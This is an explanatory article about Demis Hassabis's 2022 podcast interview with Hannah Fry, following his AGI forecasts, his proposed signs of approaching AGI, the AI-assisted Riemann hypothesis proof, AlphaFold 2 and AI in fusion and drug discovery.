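# Demis Hassabis on AGI, science and caution in his 2022 DeepMind podcast interview with Hannah Fry

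## The interview and its setting

DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (2022) is the ninth and last episode in the second season of *DeepMind: The Podcast*, a series about the London artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory. The episode came out on 15 March 2022 and lasts about 30 minutes. The mathematician Hannah Fry presents it, and her only guest is Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and its chief executive at the time. He became chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Fry asks him when a machine might have the general abilities of a human mind, what good it could do, and whether his company should ever pause to check what it is building.

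DeepMind commissioned the series, so Fry was questioning the chief of the company behind her own programme. She still asked hard questions, such as what kept him awake at night, whether society was ready, and whether DeepMind had a duty to halt. But an outside reporter would probably have pressed him on Google, which had owned DeepMind since 2014. In *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a partial transcript that a listener posted on the forum LessWrong, neither Fry nor Hassabis mentions Google, even when they discuss a halt. The journalist Hal Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for the magazine *1843* into who controlled the laboratory, that Hassabis had refused several requests for an interview. Hassabis did talk to other newspapers in those years, but the podcast was a friendlier setting.

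In its trailer of 10 January, DeepMind (2022) promised nine episodes from more than 30 interviews over six months and listed Hassabis among the interviewees, so his conversation with Fry may have been recorded some months before its release. DeepMind's episode list starts with AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, followed by language models, cooperation, robots, the route to human-level AI, science, everyday applications and fairness. The Hassabis interview comes after these episodes, so anyone who listened in order had already heard a good deal about working projects before he discussed more distant ones.

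### The guest and the presenter

Hassabis learned chess at four, and at twelve he ranked second in the world for his age, behind Judit Polgár. He told Whipple (2018), in *Probably the smartest brain in Britain*, that he then gave up top-level chess because he thought he was better as a generalist. As a teenager he co-developed the computer game *Theme Park*, which adapted to how people played it and sold 15 million copies. He studied computer science at Cambridge, ran a games studio until 2005, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL), where he worked on memory and imagination. One of his papers showed that people with amnesia also have trouble imagining new experiences. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, with the declared mission to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. He says he chose this path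 deliberately and had had a company like DeepMind in mind since his teens. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he says he first thought of himself as an engineer and that neuroscience made him a scientist.

When the season came out, Fry was Professor in the Mathematics of Cities at UCL, a BBC presenter and a bestselling author. She isn't an AI researcher, and she mostly asks Hassabis what an informed member of the public would ask.

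Fry had interviewed Hassabis for the podcast once before, in an episode that DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) dates to 17 September 2019. They discussed his life as a chess player, games designer and neuroscientist, and why AI kept him up at night, which Fry asked him again in 2022. In a later episode, *The future of intelligence*, she recalled that he had talked in their first interview about "root node" problems, whose solution unlocks many others, so he was making his case for AI in science before the 2022 conversation.

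### AGI as a stated goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the wide range of cognitive tasks people can do. Unlike a program that can only play chess or only translate, an AGI could do both, and could also understand a physics paper, write a novel or manage an electricity grid, to take some of Hodson's examples.

The definition leaves room for dispute. Hodson's version requires the system to perform at least as well as a human. Hassabis's 2026 wording requires more breadth, covering all the cognitive capabilities the brain has. One reader who commented on the LessWrong excerpts disliked the term because it suggests a single line to cross, while people's abilities vary enormously and someone good at mathematics may be hopeless at writing novels. That objection has some force against Hassabis, who tells Fry that progress will probably be incremental "and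 then a threshold will be crossed". He doesn't say, at least in the excerpts, how anyone would recognise the threshold.

In 2022 it was still a little unusual for the head of a laboratory to name AGI as his goal, and twelve years earlier it had been close to disreputable. Hodson describes Hassabis on stage in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference for people who expected machine intelligence to improve itself very rapidly. Hassabis began to say what he wanted to build, stalled, and then said "AGI". This was the first public mention of DeepMind. He had spent a year trying to get on the programme, mainly because Peter Thiel, the investor who funded the conference, might back the company. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million in funding.

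Legg remembers those years similarly. DeepMind credits him with coining the phrase "artificial general intelligence", though notes on a later Google DeepMind episode with him mention another researcher's use of it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. In the season's fifth episode, DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022), Legg told Fry that the idea of AGI had been "lunatic fringe" ten or twelve years earlier. He said that people in the field had rolled their eyes and walked away from him several times, and that some of them applied for jobs at DeepMind years later. His account calls for a little caution, because he is a founder speaking on his own company's podcast and the story proves him right. But he is fair to the doubters, acknowledging that progress then came in little bits and that powerful AGI seemed very far away. He also said that fewer people roll their eyes each year, which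 implies that some still did in 2022.

Hodson wrote in 2019 that DeepMind thought it had to go slowly so as not to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. Three years later, the company devoted a podcast episode to AGI and ended the season with its chief executive discussing it. DeepMind seemed to have become more comfortable using the term.

DeepMind's researchers disagreed about how to reach AGI. In the fifth episode, David Silver, who worked on the company's game-playing programs, argued that reinforcement learning might be enough. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and learns from a reward, such as a point for winning a game. Raia Hadsell, who directed robotics at DeepMind, asked where a reward broad enough to drive all other learning would come from. Silver thought this was slightly the wrong question, since almost any reward might do in a complex enough environment,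 and he was content for different AIs to pursue different goals. He called this a hypothesis. The listener who made the transcript was worried by the exchange because Silver seemed to leave out the danger of a capable system with bad goals. Four episodes later, Hassabis treated the choice of goals as a hard problem that needs philosophers and sociologists.

The AI that most people knew in March 2022 was a long way from any of this. Large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, already existed, and the season's second episode covers their promise and problems. But ChatGPT, which brought such a model to the general public, only came out eight months later. People knew DeepMind mostly for AlphaFold and for AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, about a decade earlier than experts had expected. Each was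 superb at one kind of task. MuZero, which the fifth episode covers, was a step towards generality, since it had mastered several board games and DeepMind was starting to apply it to practical problems. Hassabis told Fry that the systems of the day were "just kind of programs that execute, albeit they learn", and that none gave him a feeling of sentience or awareness.

### The conversation in order

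With the transcript's time marks, the main exchanges run as follows.

- 6:23: Hassabis expects a "middle zone" shortly before AGI in which systems start to feel "interesting and strange", and he names the signs he would look for: a truly original idea, a new scientific theory that holds up, and a system choosing its own problem.
- 7:07: Fry asks when, if he were a betting man, and he says AGI could come in the next decade or two.
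- 13:02: Asked about a moral compass, he says AI will need a "value system", by which he means what the goals people set for a general system lead it to want, to avoid and to trade off.
- 13:58: The best outcome, for him, is AGI that helps cure diseases such as Alzheimer's and find a new source of renewable energy, and so leads to "radical abundance", a future in which resources no longer limit people.
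- 16:01: One of his biggest worries is what humans will do with AI on the way to AGI.
- 16:42: He doesn't think society is ready yet, and he counts the podcast as part of the effort to prepare it.
- 17:07: Asked whether DeepMind has a responsibility to hit pause at any point, he answers "Potentially", and imagines the world's best mathematicians analysing the systems while work to raise their performance stops.

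At the end of the episode, Hassabis tells Fry about meeting the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, and what Hawking said to him on parting. Neither DeepMind's description of the episode nor the LessWrong excerpts give Hawking's words. Whipple's profile includes a photograph of the two men together, dated 2017, which may or may not be from the same meeting.

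### The written record

The two text sources for quoting the interview are DeepMind's one-paragraph episode description and *Excerpts on AGI*. *Excerpts on AGI* is more useful but needs more care. Its time marks run from 6:23 to 17:24, with large gaps between them. Judging by those marks and the length of the answers, it covers around five minutes of the half-hour interview, and it leaves out about the last twelve minutes.

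The listener chose what to transcribe with AGI and its risks in mind, then added headings. Some of the headings overstate what Hassabis said. The one above the last exchange refers to pausing "AI development", but he describes pausing "the pushing of the performance of these systems", which would leave plenty of research running. Another heading mentions psychologists helping to define happiness, but in the answer below it they appear only in square brackets, which mark the listener's insertions. The transcript also contains small slips, such as naming the speaker "Dennis" Hassabis at 6:23.

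None of this makes the excerpts unreliable on the main points, and some outside evidence supports them. In the last exchange, Hassabis says he told the mathematician Terence Tao that checking AI systems was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. DeepMind's reading list for the episode includes an article on the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests the subject came up. The full recording is still public on YouTube and in podcast apps, so the wording is easy to check.

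The gaps are a bigger limitation than the slips. At 17:24 Hassabis refers to a "gray zone" that Fry had been talking about, but her remark is not in the text. The description mentions the "important role of consciousness", but what he said about it is available only secondhand, from a LessWrong commenter who reports him as saying that it would be best not to create sentient AI, at least at first, to avoid the ethical problems. The description also says that Hassabis explains why he believes AGI is possible and how to get there, but hardly any of that explanation is in the excerpts. It may be in the first six minutes, or in the more than five minutes after he gives his forecast. In writing, the forecast comes with only one reason, that progress so far had been "pretty phenomenal".

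## The forecast of AGI within a decade or two

Hassabis doesn't quite make a bet in answer to Fry's betting question. In *Excerpts on AGI* he says without hedging that AGI is "coming relatively soon", but he is less definite about the timing, saying only that he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see it "in the next decade or two". A decade from the episode's release is March 2032, and two decades is March 2042.

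This commits him to very little. Hassabis gives no probability, and someone who wouldn't be very surprised by AGI in that time might put the chance at 30%. His forecast is therefore weaker than a median estimate, which gives the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. If 2042 passes without AGI, he can fairly say he never called it likely by then. Ten minutes later Fry refers to his "sort of 20-year prediction", dropping the near end of his range, and he answers her next question without correcting her.

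Shane Legg, Hassabis's co-founder, gave a more usable figure in the same season. He told Fry he had always put the chance of AGI by around 2030 at about 50-50, and still found that reasonable. If it didn't come within a decade, he guessed it would take three decades or so. No single outcome can prove a 50-50 forecast wrong, but listeners can at least infer what odds Legg would accept. Hassabis sounds several years more cautious, but the two forecasts are compatible, since anyone with a median of 2030 would be unsurprised by AGI in 2032.

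They also both reason from past progress. Legg looked at the previous ten years and imagined ten more like them, and Hassabis called the progress so far phenomenal. But the pace of progress only tells you when AGI will arrive if you know how much progress is still needed, and neither of them offers a measure of that in the excerpts.

### A threshold in a gradual process

Hassabis describes progress toward AGI as small steps, a middle zone and then a threshold. This can sound contradictory, because a gradual process has no obvious point where a threshold would fall.

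If AGI requires every ability on some long list, as Hassabis's 2026 definition does, each ability can improve smoothly and the system will still become an AGI on a particular day, when the slowest ability reaches the human level. But people probably wouldn't notice that day. The system might already have been far better than them at most of the list for years, and the last ability could be something as ordinary as remembering what it learned a month ago. Most of the strangeness would come in the middle zone, before that day.

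Hassabis's more recent remarks are consistent with this view. In a conversation at Stanford University that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said that in ten years people will look back and realise they were "standing in the foothills of the singularity", his term for the era that AGI would open.

The LessWrong reader who disliked the term AGI objected more fundamentally that general intelligence doesn't exist. On this view, evolution adapted people to a narrow set of tasks, such as recognising faces, and most people are poor at mathematics and abstract reasoning because their ancestors rarely needed either. The reader saw only separate tools, such as induction and deduction. If that is right, there may be no precise date on which AGI arrives.

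A forecast of AGI can be meaningful even if the term has a vague boundary, just as people can use the word "city" without agreeing on exactly how large a city must be. There are clear cases on both sides. The game-playing programs of 2022 were clearly not AGI, and a system that could do any desk job as well as the people now doing it would be close enough for most purposes. The vagueness makes the date uncertain by two or three years, which is tolerable in a forecast with a ten-year range but not in a much narrower one.

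Hassabis gave a different answer at Stanford. He thinks of the mind as an approximate Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Generality then depends on what a system could do in principle, so a novelist who is bad at mathematics still counts as general. This helps account for the variation between people, but it doesn't help with recognising AGI, because an ordinary laptop is general in Turing's sense too. Recognising AGI depends on whether the system can learn the task, and how well, which is again a matter of degree.

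### How the date has moved

Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Hassabis, at Davos in January 2026, called the AI systems of the time "nowhere near" AGI. He put the chance of reaching it within the decade at 50%, and in the same week he said "five to 10 years". The two estimates are not quite consistent if "the decade" ends in 2030, because the second range only starts in 2031. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary and listed gaps in abilities such as learning from a few examples, learning continuously and remembering over long periods.

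His estimates then shortened quickly. In April he called AGI within five years very likely, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a Chinese news report by 澎湃新闻. At Stanford he estimated around 2030, plus or minus a year. By July he was writing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". In August he told his staff that it was close at hand, as Nolan paraphrased him in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected it in two to three years, in an interview that Kanchwala summarised in *'It's Soon'*.

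A forecast can sound more urgent over time even if the predicted date hasn't changed. A fair comparison between Hassabis's 2022 range and a later forecast therefore has to subtract the years that have passed from the 2022 range.

| When he spoke | Time to AGI | Calendar dates | The 2022 range by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | a decade or two | 2032 to 2042 | 10 to 20 years |
| January 2026 | 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 | about 6 to 16 years |
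| June 2026 | around 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | just under 6 to 16 years |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | late 2028 to late 2029 | about 5½ to 15½ years |

Until January 2026, the near end of Hassabis's range had hardly moved. He had dropped the later years, and the rest of the change came from time passing. Between January and October, the near end moved more than two years earlier and the far end more than six. The shift is smaller when measured from his 50% figure, which fits the Stanford date fairly well, but he told the *Journal* that he keeps bringing the date closer.

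Some of these statements had a purpose beyond forecasting. The July essay argues for a new body to test frontier models, which a short timeline makes more urgent. The August note went to staff on the day he stepped down as chief executive, when Google's next flagship model was months late. Vague phrases like "close at hand" deserve less weight than his numerical estimates, though neither fact makes the forecast insincere.

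His definition has become stricter, or at least more explicit, over the same period. At Davos he said AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", including the creativity of the scientists and artists people most admire. No single person meets that standard. A stricter definition should make his forecast later, but it, too, has moved earlier, which implies that his view has changed more than the difference in dates suggests.

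The change also affects his signs of approaching AGI. In 2022 he treated an original idea and a new theory as signs to look for before AGI arrived. By 2026 that kind of creativity had become part of what he meant by AGI, so the signs might arrive together with it and leave no time for a pause.

### A truly original idea

By Hassabis's own account, AlphaGo produced something original six years before the podcast, when it found strategies that people hadn't discovered in more than 2,000 years of playing Go. He told the Stanford audience that he had been waiting for that moment before turning to science, but added that there are higher levels of creativity. So "truly" in his 2022 answer must mean more than the kind of originality AlphaGo showed.

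The best test case so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had told Terence Tao was a less pressing problem than checking AI. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with the company's AI model Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians obtain by extending the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of s. The function is zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. It follows that the number of primes up to x never differs from the standard estimate by much more than the square root of x.

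Alpöge chose the problem. He had been drawn to it since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). It is harder to separate his ideas from Claude's. In a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and that he then guided the work to the right full-scale version. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him.

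He gives one example for mathematicians. The proof derives from an argument by Stepanov that settles a parallel version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses a function that vanishes many times at each of the points being counted. Because a function can only have so many zeros, counted with their multiplicity, this limits the number of points. Differentiation reveals repeated zeros, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude instead used theta lifts, which carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. Each lift imitates a little of the missing multiplicity. Claude proposed chaining √X lifts for a sum of length X, which means a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million.

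Alpöge is an Anthropic employee, so his praise of Claude calls for some caution. But he is giving away credit for the most famous proof of his lifetime, which mathematicians don't usually do lightly. His timeline also begins with a result on Stepanov determinants that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which suggests that one ingredient came from a rival's AI. The proof took 41 days from there, though he and Claude had been working together for months.

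There is no real doubt that the proof is correct. It consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the maintainers of Lean's mathematical library confirmed that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran the proof through several independently written checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

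The claimed proof is hard to understand. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's own 265-page guide is still a draft and relies on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the proof the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results from that day, though he was glad there was a human author to talk to.

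The proof's chain of theta lifts looks like a strong candidate for a truly original idea, at least on Alpöge's description. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prized the problem partly because "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or a new connection found, to solve it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, quotes that remark and thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests the proof may be his field's "Move 37" moment, after AlphaGo's most famous move. It would be hard to deny that AI has now met the first sign as Hassabis worded it in 2022.

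It also came with little warning. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. The problem was one of the million-dollar Millennium problems, and professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them before the end of the year.

According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), Hassabis set a higher standard for AGI in October, before the proof appeared, saying that it would have to differ from current models by thinking consistently and offering original ideas.

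### A new theory that holds up

The Riemann proof doesn't count as the second sign, because Riemann supplied the conjecture and a theorem isn't a theory about nature that could turn out to be false. Hassabis made nearly the same distinction at Davos, where he acknowledged that AI had begun to tackle unproved conjectures but said that coming up with breakthrough conjectures of its own would be "much harder".

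VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists two candidates from physics, both from the same ten days in November. One is a framework for quantising gravity, and the other is a lattice definition of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. AI systems helped to produce both. But Hassabis asked for a theory that "ends up holding", and a few weeks is far too short to know whether either will. Quantum gravity is especially slow to settle because physicists have very few ways to test it.

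He has since proposed an "Einstein Test" that avoids the wait. As 程 (2026) describes it in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the test would give an AI all scientific knowledge up to 1901 and nothing later. To pass, the AI would have to derive the results of Einstein's 1905 papers without hints, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect. Physicists already know that these theories hold up, so the result would be clear at once.

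The test is clever but hard to run fairly. A single modern textbook in the training data would spoil it, and much less text survives from before 1901 than today's models are trained on. The cut-off also seems slightly too early, because Einstein's paper on light relied on measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902. The test measures genius more than generality, because only Einstein did the original work, and a system could fail the test and still do everything that most physicists do.

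### A problem of its own

The third sign was a system "coming up with its own problem that it wants to solve". The nearest case is a result from August 2026, which involved much less human guidance than the Riemann proof. Anthropic says someone asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude couldn't, but it found a new result on a related question, offered to write a paper on it, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, then studied the result, and Claude worked with another employee on a version in Lean. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but stressed that the hypothesis was no nearer to a proof.

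Claude ended up on a question that nobody had set it, which is some evidence that AI can choose its own research problems. But Anthropic calls the result an unintended by-product, and stumbling on a neighbouring problem is a much smaller achievement than surveying a field and deciding what is worth working on. OpenAI's October release of hundreds of mathematical results is even weaker evidence. According to Torres's summary of *Quanta Magazine*'s account, most came from a single prompt, so they needed very little guidance, but a person still wrote the prompt. VentureBeat concluded in late November that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

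This might reflect how companies use the systems more than what the systems can do. A model that only runs when someone gives it a task has few chances to pick its own. Researchers could test this by giving a model a large budget and no assignment, then asking experts whether it chose a good problem. Even if the model pursued that problem for weeks, they still wouldn't know whether it "wants" anything, to use Hassabis's word.

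### Intelligence without consciousness

Hassabis saw no sentience in the AI systems of 2022, though he could imagine it appearing one day. His view in 2026 is much the same, but he explains more of his reasoning. He told the Stanford audience that he doesn't think current systems are conscious, though he acknowledged that others disagree. He also said that intelligence and consciousness are "dissociable".

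Intelligence and consciousness could exist separately because they are different kinds of property. Intelligence is what a system can do, while consciousness is whether it experiences anything, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A newborn baby presumably feels a good deal but can solve almost nothing, and a chess program solves hard problems but presumably feels nothing. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual cortex, can point to objects they say they can't see, which hints at a separation even within one human brain.

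Hassabis therefore recommends that companies first build AGI as a tool, and that scientists use it to define consciousness rigorously and test systems against that definition. Society could then decide whether to cross what he calls the "second Rubicon" and make entities that at least seem conscious.

Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system with every cognitive capability of the brain, makes it harder to leave consciousness out. Many philosophers think that consciousness is a certain way of processing information, such as a brain's monitoring of its own states. If they are right, a system that meets his definition may also be conscious, and its builders wouldn't have the choice he assumes they have. He admits that philosophy and neuroscience haven't yet posed the problem well. But his plan relies on AGI to supply a definition of consciousness, so developers would have to build AGI before they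 could tell whether they had already made it conscious.

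## AlphaFold and the promise of AI for science

In the best outcome that Hassabis describes to Fry, AGI first helps with disease, the climate and energy, and radical abundance follows. He says he has "always dreamed of" this outcome, but two minutes later in *Excerpts on AGI* he also calls it "a very plausible end state", which is a claim that needs an argument.

That argument has four parts:

- Science is slow mainly because it is short of intelligence.
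- Solving certain problems opens the way to many others.
- AI can solve those problems.
- The benefits reach most people.

In the excerpts, Hassabis doesn't argue for any of them. He has since made a serious case that AI can solve problems of this kind and that the solutions lead to others. But he mostly assumes that intelligence is the bottleneck. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, he said there were too many big questions to tackle in one lifetime, so he decided to build a tool that would speed up the best experts in every field. That is a good reason to want AI, but it doesn't show that thinking is the slowest part of curing a disease. He now treats the spread of the benefits as an open problem.

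In 2019 Hassabis told Fry about "root node" problems, whose solutions open up other problems. In his conversation with Manyika, he gives three conditions that such a problem must meet before he would try today's AI on it. The possible answers must form a space too large to search by brute force. There must be enough data to learn the shape of that space, or a simulator that can produce more. And success must have a clear measure, like the score in a game. Citing AlphaFold as his main evidence, he suspects that many natural problems qualify, because things in nature have stable structures that have survived over time, and a neural network can learn the patterns in them.

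### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, usually a few hundred. In the body, the chain folds within milliseconds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The shape matters for medicine because most drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape of a single protein in the laboratory takes months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reported in 2021 that only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of laboratory structures. A computer can't try every shape, because an average protein has about 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes.

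*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), which Hassabis co-authored, describes how the second version of DeepMind's system narrows the search. Many of the clues come from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein and a mutation makes one bulkier, the protein may keep working only if the other shrinks. So when biologists line up versions of the same protein from many species, the two positions tend to change together, even if they are far apart on the chain. The idea predates AlphaFold, and researchers had begun to turn to such statistical methods by around 2010, according to *Starting at Go*.

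AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins and arranges them in a table, with a row for each protein and a column for each position on the chain. It keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, which comes to represent how the two lie in space. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of a neural network, and in each block the tables update each other. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network is designed to adjust its estimate for each pair using the triangles that the pair forms with other positions.

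The last stage turns these relationships into coordinates. The network treats each amino acid as an unattached rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. It largely ignores the requirement that neighbouring pieces join up, which lets it correct every part of the protein at once. The result then goes back through the whole network several times. The finished structure comes with a confidence score for each amino acid, so biologists know which parts to trust.

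### The CASP14 contest

The evidence that this works is unusually good, because outsiders set the test and nobody can look up the answers. The test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which takes place every two years. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains that the organisers typically give each team the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not released, and the teams have three weeks to send in predictions.

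The fourteenth contest ran from May to July 2020. Jumper and colleagues scored each prediction by laying it over the structure measured in the laboratory and taking the root-mean-square distance between matching backbone atoms, using the 95% of positions that fit best. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, and the next best method's was 2.8. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms across. With all atoms included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports the contest's own ranking scores, which were 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group.

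Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who helped assess the entries, found in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that many of AlphaFold 2's models were almost impossible to distinguish from laboratory results. The headline figure slightly overstates the system's accuracy because it leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure, which sometimes contains real mistakes, and covers protein domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins. On 3,144 whole chains that laboratories released later, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, still about the width of a carbon atom.

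### From proteins to other problems

Protein structure met Hassabis's three conditions almost perfectly, which few problems in medicine do. Decades of laboratory work had produced the roughly 150,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a number he calls "just about enough". AlphaFold 2 also relies on data about a protein's relatives, and its accuracy falls substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 of them. It is also less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins.

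Hassabis tends to give free energy as the measure of success here, since a protein should settle into a low-energy shape. But AlphaFold 2's score during training came mainly from comparing its predicted atoms with the laboratory structure, so laboratories supplied the measure of success as well as the examples. An energy calculation is used only at the end, to fix small flaws in how the parts of the structure join, and Jumper and colleagues found that it didn't improve accuracy.

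Alzheimer's is a much worse fit. Researchers still disagree about what causes it, it develops over decades, and a treatment's success depends on whether patients decline more slowly, which takes years to observe. There is no collection of known cures comparable to the 150,000 protein structures AlphaFold learned from. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape for Alzheimer's researchers, but not whether blocking that protein would help patients.

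AlphaFold also does little to support the case for AGI in particular, because it can only predict structures. Hassabis said at Stanford that people don't have to wait for AGI to benefit, since companies can branch off specialised systems along the way. Someone could accept everything he says about AI and science and still prefer many narrow systems to one general one. One argument for a general system is that people had to notice that protein structure suited AI and then design a network for it. Hassabis told Manyika that asking the right question is the hardest part of science, and a system like AlphaFold can't help scientists find that question.

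### Plasma in a tokamak

Hassabis doesn't say in the excerpts what the new energy source would be, but fusion is the obvious candidate. A month before the episode, *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) described work by DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnets to hold a plasma away from its walls. A plasma is a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. It is unstable, so the magnets need constant adjustment. Engineers normally build separate controllers for this and redo much of the work whenever they want a new plasma shape.

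The team replaced those controllers with a single neural network. They defined a reward based on the plasma shape and current they wanted, then trained the network in a simulator, usually for one to three days. They ran it on the real machine without further tuning, where it set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. In the basic test it kept the plasma's outline within 0.75 centimetres of the target on average, when 2 centimetres would have been reasonable. It also held two "droplets" of plasma in the vessel at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods could probably have done this too, with far more effort, so the main gain was saving engineers' time.

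These experiments were a long way from a power station. They tested control of the plasma and did not try to generate electricity. The vessel is 1.5 metres high, and the network controlled the plasma for about a second at a time. The simulator did not model how heat and current spread through the plasma. A commercial plant would have to produce more energy than it uses, run for long periods, breed some of its own fuel and have walls that survive years of radiation. Better control helps with some of this, but much of the rest is construction and materials testing, where physical work limits the pace.

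### The promise in 2026

AlphaFold has since exceeded what Hassabis could have claimed for it in 2022. When the episode came out, the public database held about a million predicted structures. It now has about 200 million, covering nearly every known protein, and is free for anyone to use. At Stanford he said that three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold "pretty much every day". Daily use by that many people is hard to believe, but even occasional use would be remarkable. He and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker, whose group had come second at CASP14, received the other half.

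Medicines have been slower to arrive. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021 to design drugs with AI, and he has planned to spend more time there since giving up DeepMind's top job, according to Nolan. Isomorphic's design engine also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains. These estimates help chemists choose what to make and test.

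When it announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported positive preclinical results but had not yet begun its first trials in people. AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the company's target for starting them, a year later than its original goal. A one-year delay is ordinary in this industry. But the in-house programmes the company mentions are in cancer and immunology, not Alzheimer's, the one disease Hassabis named to Fry.

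Fry interviewed Hassabis again for Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 and told him he had "made pretty good" on his promise about root node problems. This was generous, since his one finished example was AlphaFold, then five years old. He hoped for better batteries and a room-temperature superconductor, and said DeepMind was helping Google's quantum computing team correct errors. He had also just announced a closer partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American fusion start-up, to help it contain its plasma and perhaps design materials. These were sensible projects, but none had yet produced anything like AlphaFold. Six months later, at Stanford, he more or less conceded the point, saying that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds" and that the industry should stop talking hypothetically about curing cancer and do it.

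### Limits other than intelligence

Clinical trials are the clearest example of a delay that better thinking can't remove. Suppose a drug takes twelve years, five to find a candidate and seven to test it in people and win approval. Even instant design would save only five. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in about two days in January 2020, so faster design could have saved two days at most. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in December. That was exceptionally fast, partly because of political will and because governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

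Hassabis's answer is to make discovery faster and cheaper. He hopes Isomorphic can cut the time from years to months and the cost from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less. But the usual estimates in the billions include trials and all the candidates that fail in them, so faster design alone can't save that much. His plan for a virtual cell is a better answer, a simulation realistic enough for biologists to run most of their experiments on it and use the laboratory to check the results. If it could also predict which drugs will fail in people, companies would run fewer failed trials. He has wanted to build one for over twenty years, and he told Manyika that the next stage might be a single chain of reactions, followed by a yeast cell.

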